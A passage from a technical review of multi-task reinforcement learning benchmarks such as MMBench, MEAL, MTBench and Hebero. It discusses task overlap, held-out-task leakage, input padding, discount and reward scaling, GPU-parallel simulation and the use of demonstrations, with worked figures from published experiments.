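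The published results include no such matrix for MMBench, but comparing one shared agent with many separate agents gives some indication. If the suite were full of near-copies, the shared agent should learn more from the same amount of experience. Hansen and colleagues trained Newt, the shared agent, for 100 million steps in total, or 500,000 per task, and it scored 0.44. Separate agents with the same number of steps per task averaged 0.65 and scored higher in all ten domains. The comparison is rough, because 200 separate networks have far more capacity than one shared network, while Newt had demonstrations, which should have helped it. The result suggests that whatever the tasks have in common was too little, or too hard for Newt to use, to make up for the difficulty of learning them together.

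Newt came closest to matching the separate agents in ManiSkill3, the domain with all the picking tasks, where it scored 0.69 against their 0.77. The widest gap was in Box2D, at 0.33 against 0.87. Hansen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning did poorly in Box2D, MuJoCo and Atari because the tasks in these domains are relatively unique. That is plausible for Atari, where the games share little beyond their controls. It is less plausible for Box2D, whose eight tasks are versions of two games, or for MuJoCo, whose six robots all closely resemble robots elsewhere in the suite. One possible explanation is that each simulator describes the robot's body in its own way, so an agent can't recognize a Hopper it has already learned to control, and tasks that look redundant to a reader may be almost unrelated to the agent.

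Within Atari, the evidence for overlap is mixed. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compared one agent trained on 26 games with 26 agents trained on one game each. The shared agent had a higher mean score relative to human players but a lower median. The paper interprets the higher mean as net positive transfer, but a few very large gains can raise a mean, and the lower median suggests that most games did not benefit.

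### Measuring overlap by ranking

Someone who runs a suite to compare methods may care less about transfer than about whether a task changes the verdict. Two tasks that always put the methods in the same order are redundant for that purpose, even if no skill carries over between them. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement. For n methods,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's rank on one task and its rank on the other. Identical orders give 1, and exactly opposite orders give −1.

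The same calculation works for groups of tasks, such as MEAL's levels. Tomilin and colleagues report the average soup delivery of several continual-learning methods on each level. One is plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to prevent forgetting, and four others discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
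| EWC | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| MAS | 1.28 | 1.07 | 0.81 |
| Online EWC | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.13 |
| Online MAS | 1.63 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

These five methods rank in the same order on Levels 2 and 3, so ρ is 1. Between Levels 1 and 2, Online MAS drops from first place to fourth and ρ is only 0.4. Running only Level 1 would therefore give a misleading picture of Online MAS. Running Level 3 after Level 2 would add little information about how these methods rank.

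Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion. On Level 1, Online MAS leads Online EWC by 0.02, well within the margin of error. If they swapped places, the correlation with Level 2 would rise from 0.4 to 0.7. The ranking also depends on which methods a researcher includes, and a future method built for cooperation might do well only on Level 3, where agents have to divide the work. Rankings can justify leaving tasks out of a comparison to save computing time, but a claim that an agent has 200 different skills needs evidence from transfer, or at least a close look at the task list.

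### Held-out tasks and leakage

Overlap between tasks is most harmful when a researcher wants to test an agent on something new. If the training set contains a near-copy of a held-out task, the agent may do well by repeating what it already knows. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test reaches the agent during training.

When a benchmark includes several copies of a task, a random split that holds out one copy will almost always leave another in training. Suppose a researcher holds out 20 of MMBench's 200 tasks at random, and one of them is the ordinary cart-pole balancing task from ManiSkill3. Cart-pole balancing stays out of training only if the other two copies, from DMControl and MiniArcade, are both among the other 19 held-out tasks. The chance of that is (19 × 18) ÷ (199 × 198), or less than 1 percent. Splitting by family avoids this by holding out either all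 the cart-pole tasks or none of them.

How much a held-out task should differ from the training tasks depends on the claim being tested. *TD-MPC2* tested transfer on ten tasks, five from Meta-World and five from DMControl. The held-out Meta-World tasks use the same arm and table as the training tasks, so success on them would show that an agent can learn a new task with a familiar robot, which is useful but narrower than adapting to a new body.

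MMBench's 20 held-out tasks come from several domains and include new bodies. In the preprint, Hansen and colleagues trained Newt further on each task separately, without demonstrations, and compared it with an agent that started from scratch. Before this training, Newt averaged 0.192 and the other agent 0.013. After 100,000 steps, Newt reached 0.868 and the other agent 0.480. Newt's earlier training can't account for all of its final score, since an agent without it reached more than half that score.

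Some of these tests were hard even though they were close to the training set. In ten unseen manipulation tasks, Newt had to push or pick up unfamiliar objects with no further practice. It succeeded in 10.5 percent of picking attempts and 0.3 percent of pushing attempts. When Hansen and colleagues replaced the object's name in the written instruction with "cube", a word from training, the success rate rose to 21 percent for pushing and fell to zero for picking.

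Held-out sets also differ between papers. The preprint describes 220 tasks, 20 of them held out. The abstract of the version Hansen and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 mentions the 200 training tasks but not the number held out. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains on the same 200 tasks and holds out 28, without explaining the extra eight.

In the later paper, Newt scores 0.48 after 100,000 steps on the new tasks, far below the 0.868 in the preprint. The later paper started from a model trained for only 10 million steps, so the lower score may come from the shorter training, the different tasks or both. It reports that a rival agent, MR.Q, reached 0.55 at the same point and finished ahead of Newt on 17 of the 28 tasks. That comparison is fair because both agents faced the same tasks under the same rules, but comparing MR.Q's 0.55 with the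 preprint's 0.868 would be meaningless. Authors can prevent such confusion by naming the held-out tasks.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) introduced MMBench2, a dataset of recorded behavior that uses MMBench's 200 tasks for training and holds out ten tasks written for the new dataset. Models released before those ten tasks existed cannot have trained on them. This protection lasts only until developers start training or tuning on the new tasks. Tuning alone weakens it, because a researcher who tries eight learning rates and keeps the one that works best on the held-out tasks has used those tasks to shape the agent. A separate set of tasks for tuning avoids this.

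Generators can produce new test tasks with almost no extra work. Tomilin and colleagues report their main scores on the training kitchens because they want to measure how much agents forget. To test transfer, a researcher could generate more kitchens from a new seed. Level 1's grids are small, so the researcher might also check that no new kitchen repeats or mirrors one from training.

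## Fitting different tasks to one agent

A neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so unmodified tasks from ten different sources do not fit one agent. MMBench's tasks differ in observation and action size, episode length and reward scale. Some also look identical to the agent but have different goals. Designers can fix each of these problems, but every fix affects what the final score measures.

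### Observations and actions of different sizes

The table gives the ranges that Hansen and colleagues list for each domain. Episode lengths are measured in agent decisions, and in many domains the simulator applies each action twice.

| Domain | Numbers per observation | Numbers per action | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl | 3 to 78 | 1 to 12 | 500 |
| DMControl Extended | 3 to 19 | 1 to 7 | 500 |
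| Meta-World | 39 | 4 | 100 |
| ManiSkill3 | 10 to 42 | 1 to 12 | 25 to 500 |
| MuJoCo | 4 to 105 | 1 to 8 | 50 to 1,000 |
| MiniArcade | 4 to 44 | 1 to 2 | 200 to 500 |
| Box2D | 8 to 24 | 2 to 4 | 500 |
| RoboDesk | 73 | 5 | 100 |
| OGBench | 9 to 42 | 2 to 8 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Atari | 128 | 3 | 1,000 |

Hansen and colleagues give every observation 128 places and every action 16. Tasks that need fewer leave the rest empty (padding), and a mask marks for the agent which places are in use. Only Atari fills all 128 observation places, and no task uses more than 12 of the 16 action places.

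The mask matters most for actions. Many agents receive a bonus for entropy, the randomness of their actions, to keep them exploring. On a task with one real action, an agent without a mask could collect this bonus by acting randomly in the 15 empty places while hardly exploring with the real one. *TD-MPC2*, whose method Newt extends, masks the empty places during training and use, so they add nothing to the entropy bonus and errors in them cannot distort the agent's estimates of future reward.

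Masking also affects how much each task counts when an agent learns by imitation. If the training loss averages the squared error over all 16 places, a task whose actions use 12 of them has 12 times as many places where errors can occur as a task whose actions use one, so it influences the network much more. Hansen and colleagues mask the loss of their imitation baseline so that every action counts equally, however many places it uses.

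Padding makes the lists the same length, but a number in the same position can still mean different things in different tasks. Meta-World avoids this problem by using one format for all 50 tasks. According to McLean and colleagues, the fifth to seventh numbers are always the position of the first object, and the places for a second object are zero if the task has only one. This works because every task uses the same arm. In MMBench, by contrast, the fifth number is an object's coordinate in a Meta-World task and a byte of console memory in an Atari game. The network has to learn from experience what the numbers mean in each domain.

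Putting different robots' tasks into one format doesn't guarantee that training on one robot helps with another. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained agents on several suites drawn from 283 tasks. Training on tasks together usually helped when they shared a robot body. It also helped on some suites that mixed bodies, but on the others the shared agent learned slightly more slowly.

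The problem is worst in Atari. Each game stores its variables at different memory addresses, so learning where to find the ball's position in Pong doesn't help an agent find the puck in Ice Hockey. Newt's average Atari score was 0.14 after 20 million training steps across all tasks and 0.13 after 100 million. Over the same range, separate agents improved from 0.13 to 0.24. Sparse rewards may partly explain why Newt did not improve, but an Atari score in MMBench also depends on how well an agent decodes 27 unrelated memory layouts. The score is therefore not comparable with one from an agent that sees the screen.

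Images are a more uniform format, and every MMBench task can supply them at 224 × 224 pixels. Hansen and colleagues added images to a trained Newt agent and trained it for another 30 million steps. The average score rose only from 0.438 to 0.442. It rose by 0.125 in RoboDesk and 0.069 in Meta-World, where the agent handles objects, and fell by 0.029 in DMControl. The extra training could account for some of the gains. Images also need much more graphics memory, especially when the agent's past experience is stored in that memory, so most published MMBench experiments use the padded lists.

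### Telling the agent which task it faces

In RoboDesk, every observation describes the robot and all the objects on the desk, so only a label can tell the agent whether the current task is Push Red or Push Green. A common alternative to the one-hot label is a learned embedding, which gives each task a short list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. Tasks that call for similar behavior can end up with similar embeddings. In Nauman and colleagues' experiments, the embeddings of 80 tasks clustered by robot body.

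Another option is to give each task its own output layer, or head, on top of shared layers. Nauman and colleagues compared heads with embeddings on nine tasks for a simulated humanoid. Embeddings did better at every network size, and they need fewer weights because a new task adds only a short list of numbers.

MMBench describes each task with a written instruction that gives the body and then the goal, for example "2D walker with 6 controllable joints across 2 legs" followed by "Run forward as fast as possible." CLIP, a model that an earlier project trained to match text with images, converts the instruction into 512 numbers. Newt's encoder receives these alongside the 128 observation numbers, so four-fifths of its input describes the task. CLIP's weights stay fixed, so the software can compute each instruction's numbers once and store them.

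When Hansen and colleagues trained Newt without the instructions, its average score on the 200 tasks fell from 0.438 to 0.371. The largest losses were in domains such as RoboDesk, where the agent can't tell the tasks apart from observations alone. Newt still kept about 85 percent of its score, so most tasks must be recognizable from what the agent observes. Padding probably helps, because the number of empty places is a clue to the domain.

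Newt performed just as well on the training tasks when its instructions were replaced with task indices. The instructions evidently helped Newt tell the tasks apart, which an arbitrary number does equally well. A high score on the 200 training tasks is therefore no evidence that an agent understands language.

Language should have its advantage on new tasks, which an index cannot represent. Learned embeddings partly get around this limit. *TD-MPC2* suggests starting a new task with the embedding of a similar old one, or with a random list of numbers. Nauman and colleagues tested a version of this with a simulated hand that had learned to manipulate 85 objects. For each of 29 new objects, they tried the existing embeddings, kept the one that worked best, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They used only 300 steps of experience to choose, and the hand succeeded more than 90 percent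 of the time.

That result depends on the new tasks being close to the old ones. Even an embedding picked at random from the training set did reasonably well, so the 29 objects apparently did not require very different behavior. The method also needs some experience of the new task, whereas an instruction is available before the agent acts.

Newt used language poorly on new tasks. Replacing an unfamiliar object's name with "cube" in the instruction made Newt far better at pushing the object but unable to pick it up. One explanation is that ManiSkill3 has 13 training tasks about picking up different named objects but only one about pushing, which uses a cube. Newt could have learned that the word after "pick" varies, but little in its training would have taught it the same about "push."

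Hansen and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is the small number of instructions, since each task has one fixed sentence. They suggest rewording the instructions during training, pretraining on other text, or letting the agent read individual words instead of one summary of the sentence. Any of these would change the benchmark's inputs, so a comparison on held-out tasks would partly test who had the better instructions.

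### Episodes of different lengths

An episode lasts 25 steps in some MMBench tasks and 1,000 in others, so a single discount factor γ would suit some tasks badly. An agent looks roughly 1 ÷ (1 − γ) steps ahead. At γ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps away is worth 0.6 percent of an immediate one, so an agent in a long maze would give little weight to the later consequences of its actions. At γ = 0.995, the agent would have to estimate rewards over hundreds of steps, which is harder to do accurately and unnecessary in a 25-step task.

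Hansen and colleagues use a domain's customary discount where it has one. Otherwise, they calculate it from the episode length T:

γ = clip( (T/5 − 1) ÷ (T/5), 0.95, 0.995 )

The clip function sets any result below 0.95 to 0.95 and any result above 0.995 to 0.995. The fraction inside equals 1 − 5/T, so without clipping, the agent would look ahead about a fifth of an episode.

| Episode length T | (T/5 − 1) ÷ (T/5) | Discount γ | Steps the agent looks ahead |
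|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 200 |

With MMBench's episode lengths, only the lower limit changes the result, and it makes a large difference to the shortest tasks. In a 25-step episode, a reward on the last step would be worth less than half a percent of a reward on the first step at γ = 0.80, compared with 29 percent at γ = 0.95.

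The formula is a rule of thumb that suits tasks with rewards throughout the episode. In a 500-step task with a single reward on the final step, discounting reduces that reward to less than 1 percent of its full value when seen from the start. The discount also depends on the episode length, which the task's designer chooses. Cutting a task from 1,000 steps to 500 makes the agent look half as far ahead, even if nothing else about the task changes. The reported score uses success or undiscounted return, so the agent trains on a slightly different objective from the one it is judged on.

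Hansen and colleagues' ablations, which remove or change one part of a system at a time, don't test a single discount for all tasks. There is some evidence that a suite can work without separate discounts, since Nauman and colleagues trained one agent on 80 Meta-World and DMControl tasks without them. Episodes in those tasks last 200 or 1,000 steps, a fivefold range, while MMBench's range is fortyfold.

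MMBench's budget counts steps, so agents get many more attempts at short tasks than at long ones, and separate discounts don't correct this. With 500,000 steps per task, an agent gets 20,000 attempts at a 25-step task and only 500 at a 1,000-step game. Giving every task the same number of attempts would take 40 times as many steps on the game as on the short task.

### Rewards of different sizes

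Most of the agents discussed here learn a value function, a network that predicts the discounted sum of future rewards from a given state and action. If Q is the current prediction, training moves it toward a target

y = r + γ × (predicted value of the next state)

where r is the reward just received. The traditional loss is the squared error, (Q − y)², and its effect on the network's weights is proportional to the gap between Q and y.

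When one network learns all the tasks, those with large rewards can therefore dominate its training. For example, one task might give a reward of up to 10 per step and another up to 1,200, which are roughly the maximum rewards for the same pick-and-place task in Meta-World's newer and older versions. If the network's relative error is the same on both, its errors on the high-reward task are 120 times as large and its squared errors 14,400 times as large. A batch of experience from both tasks will then change the weights mainly to suit the high-reward one. Nauman and colleagues call this an implicit prioritization of tasks. When they used squared error, they measured large differences between tasks in the size of errors and weight updates.

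Differences in value scale also affect the policy. In agents such as SAC, the policy maximizes predicted value plus an entropy bonus. A bonus that is negligible beside a value of 5,000 may overwhelm a value of 1, so the same agent could act almost without variation in one task and almost at random in another. Newt counters this by rescaling its policy loss according to the range of recent value estimates, ignoring the highest and lowest 5 percent.

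A direct remedy is to rescale the rewards of each task. Nauman and colleagues keep a record, G, of the largest return seen so far in a task, ignoring its sign, and replace each reward r with

r × V ÷ (G + λ)

V is the largest value the network can represent, and λ leaves room for the entropy bonus. Suppose V is 10 and λ is negligible. The scaling multiplies rewards by 0.005 in a task whose best return is 2,000 and by 2 in a task whose best return is 5, so the best return in both becomes 10. But G can only rise, so a single exceptional episode permanently shrinks the task's other rewards. The scaled rewards in stored experience also change whenever the agent achieves a new best return.

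Another remedy is to have the network output a probability for each of a fixed set of bins instead of a single value. The prediction is the average of the bin values, weighted by those probabilities. The network is trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The gradient of this loss for each bin's output is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, which can't exceed 1 whether the value is 5 or 5,000. The size of the rewards therefore has much less influence on the size of the updates.

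The bins still have to cover every task's values. Nauman and colleagues space them evenly and use the rescaled rewards to keep values within range. Newt uses 101 bins on a logarithmic scale. With the transformation ln(1 + x), for example, a value of 10 becomes 2.4 and a value of 1,200 becomes 7.1, so one set of bins can cover both. But the scale is less precise for large values. Values of 1,000 and 1,010 end up only 0.01 apart, which makes it harder for the agent to distinguish a good action from a slightly better one in a task with large rewards.

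Nauman and colleagues compared the remedies on their nine humanoid tasks. Rescaling the rewards helped somewhat, and combining it with a cross-entropy loss balanced the updates better. They then tried every combination of three changes: a larger value network, cross-entropy with rescaling, and task embeddings. Removing any of the three reduced performance, but the larger network accounted for about 60 percent of the total improvement.

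A benchmark designer could avoid much of this by giving all tasks similar rewards. McLean and colleagues recommend doing so after finding that every multi-task method they tested did better on Meta-World's more even rewards. However, such a benchmark would not test whether a method can cope with uneven rewards, which is useful to know for an agent meant to handle tasks from many sources.

### Newt and the effect of its size

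Newt is a world model, a network that learns to predict the consequences of actions. An encoder compresses the observation and instruction into 512 numbers. Other parts of the network use this compressed state and a possible action to predict the next compressed state, the reward and the value. A policy network suggests actions. Every part also receives the instruction directly. Newt does not have to reconstruct the original observation, so the compressed state can omit details that don't help predict rewards or future states.

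To choose an action, Newt considers 512 sequences of three actions, some of them suggested by the policy. It uses the model to estimate the return of each sequence, then samples new sequences close to the best 64. After six rounds, it carries out the first action of the chosen sequence and plans again. Turning planning off lowered scores in most domains, though in MuJoCo the policy alone sometimes did better. Before online training begins, Newt learns from MMBench's demonstrations.

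The standard version of Newt has about 20 million weights. More than half belong to five copies of the value network, and Newt takes the lowest prediction from a random subset of them when it calculates a target. This makes it less likely to choose actions whose value it has overestimated.

Hansen and colleagues trained versions with 2, 5, 20 and 80 million weights, and varied the batch size (the number of samples in each update) from 128 to 1,024. Larger models and batches gave clear gains up to a point, although earlier single-task work had found that model size made little difference. Hansen and colleagues conjecture that the best combination of model and batch size depends on the number of tasks, and that suites with more tasks will need larger models and batches.

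Nauman and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the humanoid tasks. Enlarging the network stopped helping agents trained on one task at around 64 million weights, but it was still helping an agent trained on all nine beyond 250 million. Larger networks also had fewer gradient conflicts, cases where an update that helps one task harms another. A method that does badly on 200 tasks may therefore just have too small a network, so a fair comparison should try more than one size.

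The settings of the competing methods also affect the comparison. Hansen and colleagues gave their versions of PPO and FastTD3 (an algorithm designed for many parallel simulators) the same instructions and per-task discounts as Newt. They also enlarged PPO's network, scaled down its rewards and changed several other settings, which together roughly doubled its score, though it stayed well below Newt's. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* kept MMBench's instruction embeddings for all its agents, including MR.Q, Newt's later rival. An agent that used task indices could be compared fairly on the 200 training tasks, but its developers would need a rule for labeling new tasks before they could test it on the held-out ones.

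## Producing enough simulated experience

Even when the tasks share a format, the agent still has to practice them. Newt trains for only 500,000 steps on each of MMBench's 200 tasks. The single-task agents averaged a score of 0.38 after 100,000 steps per task and were still improving beyond 500,000. Training Newt for 5 million steps per task would take a billion steps in total, or about 46 days on two RTX 5090s. Designers can reduce the computation each step requires, or supply demonstrations so that the agent needs fewer steps.

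### Where the time goes

During training, a simulator computes what each action does, a renderer draws an image if the agent uses one, neural networks choose actions and learn from the results, and the computer moves data between these parts. Traditionally, the main processor runs the simulator and a graphics card runs the networks, so observations and actions must move between them at every step. Joshi and colleagues identify these frequent, slow transfers as a major source of delay.

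Newt's networks do a lot of work per step. Planning alone requires 512 × 3 × 6 = 9,216 predicted steps for every real one. Newt also updates its weights about once every 13 steps, or 7.5 million times in a full run. Hansen and colleagues give these running times for 100 million steps across all 200 tasks:

| Observations | Graphics cards | Days | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | One RTX 3090 | 11.2 | 103 |
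| Lists of numbers | Two RTX 3090s | 7.3 | 159 |
| Lists of numbers | Two RTX 5090s | 4.6 | 252 |
| Numbers and images | Two RTX PRO 6000s | 4.7 | 246 |

Replacing two RTX 3090s with two RTX 5090s saved 2.7 of the 7.3 days. The machines had the same model of main processor, so the saving must come mostly from work on the graphics cards. If the newer card is two to three times as fast, that work took roughly 4.1 to 5.4 of the 7.3 days. Even if simulation took no time, a run on the older cards would then still take at least four days. Faster simulation therefore helps a small, simple agent much more than it would help Newt.

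### Running the original simulators side by side

MMBench keeps the original simulators and runs them asynchronously, so many compute at the same time on different processor cores. If they ran one after another, each would have to wait for the other 199. The processor in the timings above has 32 cores, so with 200 tasks several simulators still have to share each core.

Because episodes differ in length, the software restarts each task as soon as its episode ends, so that short tasks don't wait for long ones. It also renders images asynchronously and passes them through the image network in batches. Splitting the work across two RTX 3090s cut the running time by 35 percent, compared with the 50 percent that a perfect split would give.

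This approach is slow, but it works for almost any task because the designers don't have to reproduce the original physics. Where an MMBench task differs from its original, as with the disabled early endings, it is because Hansen and colleagues chose to change it, not because the simulator changed.

### Rewriting the tasks for a graphics card

In GPU-parallel simulation, the graphics card stores the state of thousands of copies of an environment as large arrays and advances them all together. The agent's networks read the observations from the same memory, so the data never has to leave the card.

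Joshi and colleagues implemented 20 locomotion tasks and Meta-World's 50 manipulation tasks in IsaacGym, a GPU simulator from NVIDIA. Their code simulates many copies of each task, grouped in a separate block. On the manipulation tasks, PPO agents trained with 24,576 copies in total, or about 490 per task.

The 40 tasks in Hebero, the 2026 framework by Zhang and colleagues, differ more from one another. They come from LIBERO, a collection of robot manipulation tasks with many different objects and scenes. Before training, a program converts each task into a file listing its objects, starting regions and success conditions. Each copy of the environment loads only the objects its task needs. The software assigns tasks to copies in rotation so that every task gets the same number of copies, and all the copies share one simulator, one renderer and one policy update.

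With 1,600 copies, Hebero simulates about 7,500 steps per second on one NVIDIA L20, a data-center card, compared with 2,200 for the original simulator on a 96-core machine. This 3.4-fold speedup is far smaller than those people often associate with GPU simulation, but the baseline was a very large computer. The difference in memory use is much greater. The original used 1.5 terabytes of main memory, almost a gigabyte per copy, while Hebero used 10.6 gigabytes of graphics memory. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding copies per task raised the success rate within a fixed amount of training time.

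Tomilin and colleagues built MEAL in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs to run on graphics cards. The kitchens, the agents' networks and the learning algorithm all run on the card. MEAL pads smaller kitchens with walls so that every kitchen in a sequence has the same dimensions. On one H100, a fast data-center card, 100 million steps take about two minutes, so training for that many steps on each of 100 tasks takes a little over three hours.

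The table converts the published speeds to the time needed for 100 million steps, including learning.

| System | Tasks trained together | Algorithm | Hardware | Time for 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 200 | Newt | Two RTX 5090s | 4.6 days |
| MTBench | 10 | SAC | One graphics card | About 6 hours |
| MTBench | 10 | PPO | One graphics card | About 11 minutes |
| Hebero | 40 | Variants of PPO | Eight L20s | About 21 minutes |
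| MEAL | 1 | PPO for several agents | One H100 | About 2 minutes |

The 3,300-fold gap between the first and last rows reflects differences in the agents and tasks as well as the simulators. MEAL's agents have networks with two layers of 128 units, while Newt has 20 million weights and plans every action. The rules of a kitchen on a grid are also much simpler than the physics of a robot arm.

The savings in compute are still large for physical simulation with a simple learner. Zhang and colleagues report that MTBench runs all 50 manipulation tasks at about 69,000 steps per second, so a billion steps would take about four hours. Joshi and colleagues compared 12 methods, running each ten times for a billion steps. If every method had run at that speed, the 50-task comparison would have taken about 480 GPU-hours, compared with the 1,250 estimated earlier for the five methods in Meta-World+.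 Some methods were slower, so the real figure is higher.

Faster simulation doesn't always reduce the compute a study uses, because researchers may use the time saved for longer runs. In Hebero's main comparison, each run used eight L20 GPUs for about two days. Nine configurations with three runs each come to more than 10,000 GPU-hours.

### What a rewrite changes

A new simulator can change a task even when its name and goal stay the same. Joshi and colleagues replaced the robot arm in Meta-World and retuned the rewards, so an agent's score on their version is not a Meta-World score. Zhang and colleagues changed less, keeping LIBERO's success conditions and the objects' shapes, joints and physical properties. But two physics engines can still handle contact differently, so a cup that stays in the gripper in one may slip in the other. Researchers could check for such differences directly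 by training policies in each simulator and testing them in the other. If success rates drop sharply in both directions, the two versions are different tasks for practical purposes.

The problem is smaller for a game with exact rules. In Overcooked, an agent either picks up an onion or doesn't, so a programmer can in principle reproduce the original game exactly.

Using one engine also limits the variety of tasks. Even within MTBench, Joshi and colleagues train manipulation and locomotion agents separately, so no single agent has to learn all 70 tasks. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that Overcooked is a narrow domain with only discrete actions. Moving all of MMBench to IsaacGym would require rewriting its 27 Atari games and 19 arcade games.

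Images reduce the speed advantage of GPU simulation. MTBench gives agents only lists of numbers, not images, because Joshi and colleagues wanted to keep the simulation fast. GPU simulation can still support images, as Hebero does. Zhang and colleagues used Hebero to train a successful visual policy.

### Why the simulator can change which algorithm wins

Yu and colleagues found that SAC beat PPO by almost 38 points on ten Meta-World tasks. In MTBench, PPO reaches a much higher success rate than SAC in far less time. The different robot and rewards may explain part of the reversal, but parallel simulation probably also favors PPO.

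When 24,576 copies each take 32 steps, PPO has 786,432 fresh steps to learn from before it collects more. A large batch averages out much of the noise in the updates. Joshi and colleagues' settings give about 61,000 updates over 200 million steps.

SAC needs many more updates than PPO. According to Joshi and colleagues, its stability and performance depend heavily on making at least about one update per environment step. With 4,096 copies, that would mean 4,096 updates each time the simulator moved forward. They made 32, which still comes to about 1.6 million updates over 200 million steps, 25 times as many as PPO. Those updates took up most of SAC's 12-hour run. At the same pace, one update per environment step would have taken 64 days.

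Some algorithms do well because the batches are huge. PPO normally trains a value network, or critic. Joshi and colleagues found that conflicts between tasks affected the critic's updates much more than the policy's, so they also tested GRPO, a variant of PPO that other researchers developed for language models. GRPO has no critic and learns directly from the rewards in complete episodes. These rewards are noisier than a critic's estimates, but a large enough batch averages out the noise. On the 50 manipulation tasks, GRPO succeeded 74.5 percent of the time and ordinary PPO 63.3 percent.

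GRPO's batch for those 50 tasks contains 24,576 × 150 steps, or about 3.7 million. At that batch size, MMBench's whole budget of 100 million steps would allow only 27 rounds of learning. The small budget may also partly explain PPO's weak result on MMBench. A method that performs poorly with 500,000 steps per task may do well with the 20 million that each task receives in MTBench's billion-step runs.

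Reusing old data does not always hurt performance in parallel simulation. Joshi and colleagues adapted PQN, a form of Q-learning designed for many parallel environments. It estimates the value of each action without storing much past experience. Their version limits each of the robot's four action numbers to three possible values. On ten tasks, its success rate eventually came close to PPO's.

Methods that compute a separate gradient for each task must also store all those gradients. Two of them, PCGrad and CAGrad, adjust the gradients to reduce conflicts between tasks. Joshi and colleagues ran these with 24,576 copies on ten tasks but only 8,192 and 6,144 on fifty, probably because of memory limits. With more tasks, such methods would have to use fewer copies or store fewer gradients, while PPO could keep its full batch.

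Joshi and colleagues conclude that researchers using parallel simulation should care more about running time than about the number of steps. That makes sense if the agent will only practice in a simulator, but the number of steps matters more for learning on physical robots. A robot making 20 decisions per second would need about seven hours for 500,000 steps and more than 11 days for 20 million. Researchers can report both measures, because the best algorithm by one may be a poor choice by the other.

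### Memory for past experience

An agent that reuses experience usually keeps it in a fixed-size store called a replay buffer. Newt's buffer holds 10 million steps, or 50,000 per task if all tasks have equal shares. That is 2,000 episodes of a 25-step task but only 50 episodes of an Atari game. New steps replace the oldest, so by the end of training the buffer holds only the last tenth of the run.

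A step in MMBench consists of 128 observation numbers, 16 action numbers and a reward. At four bytes per number, 10 million steps take about 5.8 gigabytes, which fits easily on one graphics card. Storing the instruction's 512 numbers with every step instead of once per task would add about 20 gigabytes.

Images change the calculation:

| What the buffer stores for each step | Memory for 10 million steps |
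|---|---|
| Observation, action and reward as numbers | 5.8 GB |
| A summary of the image in 768 numbers | 31 GB |
| The full 224 × 224 color image, uncompressed | 1,500 GB |

Newt uses the 768-number summary of each image produced by DINOv2, an image network that another group had already trained. DINOv2's weights stay fixed, so the software can compute each summary once and reuse it. But even the summaries nearly fill the 32 gigabytes of an RTX 5090, which probably explains why Hansen and colleagues used cards with much more memory for their image runs. An agent that trains its image network on the tasks cannot rely on stored summaries, because they go out of date whenever the network changes.

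The buffer also limits the number of tasks. If 1,000 tasks shared the same 10 million steps, each would have 10,000, or only ten episodes of an Atari game. Hansen and colleagues suggest that managing stored data in new ways, instead of discarding the oldest steps first, could help. PPO avoids the problem because it keeps only its latest batch.

A large buffer can also hold little history from each copy when there are many copies. The SAC agents in MTBench store 5 million steps from 4,096 copies, which is about 1,220 steps, or roughly eight episodes, per copy. The agents therefore lose old experience quickly.

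### Demonstrations in place of experience

MMBench comes with 4,020 demonstrations, recorded by the single-task agents that took about 1,300 GPU-hours to train. Hansen and colleagues left out episodes that failed or had a return more than 25 percent below the median for the task. The number of demonstrations per task depends on difficulty, with 10 for each Meta-World task, 20 for most others, and 40 for each Atari and Box2D task.

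Multiplying these counts by the episode lengths gives between 1.8 and 2.5 million recorded steps, about 2 percent of Newt's online budget. Atari accounts for around half of them because its episodes are so long. Newt uses the recordings in four ways:

1. Before any online practice, it trains all its networks on the demonstrations, including those that predict rewards and future states.
2. Early in online training, its planner stays close to the policy it learned from the demonstrations. This restriction fades out by 12 million steps.
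3. Half of every training batch comes from the demonstrations.
4. An extra term in the policy's loss penalizes actions that differ from those in the training batch.

The planner needs the restriction because Newt's value estimates are still poor when online training starts, and planning with them gives worse actions than the pretrained policy. Because of the third use, Newt trains on a recorded step 40 to 60 times as often as on one it collected itself over a full run.

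Hansen and colleagues tested what the demonstrations add to Newt by removing all of them from one version, the pretraining from another, and the imitation penalty from a third. The full version learned best, and they report that each use of the demonstrations they tested helps, most of all in tasks where an agent struggles to find any reward. The results are learning curves, which show how the versions rank more clearly than the size of each effect.

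Some domains remained hard even with demonstrations. In MuJoCo, Box2D and Atari, Newt often scored about the same as a policy that only imitated the demonstrations. Online practice therefore added little in those domains, and Newt's scores there reflect the demonstrations more than its ability to learn by trial and error.

Hebero gives a clearer idea of how much the method of using demonstrations can matter. Zhang and colleagues trained every agent online with PPO on the same 40 tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task and a reward for keeping the robot and objects close to the recorded motion. The agents differed in what else they did with the recordings, and some also gave extra weight to tasks with low success rates.

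| Additional use of demonstrations | Success with equal task weights | Success with extra weight on weak tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 44.9% |
| Imitation before online training | 47.5% | Not tested |
| Imitation during online training, fading as the agent improves | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Recorded actions as a constraint on the policy | Not tested | 68.5% |
| Starting episodes from recorded states | Not tested | 66.4% |

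Imitation before training did not help beyond the margin of error, while imitation during training raised success by almost 25 points. The best and worst agents differed by 45 points, although all used the same base algorithm and recordings. A benchmark that supplies demonstrations therefore tests both how well a method uses them and how well it learns from its own experience.

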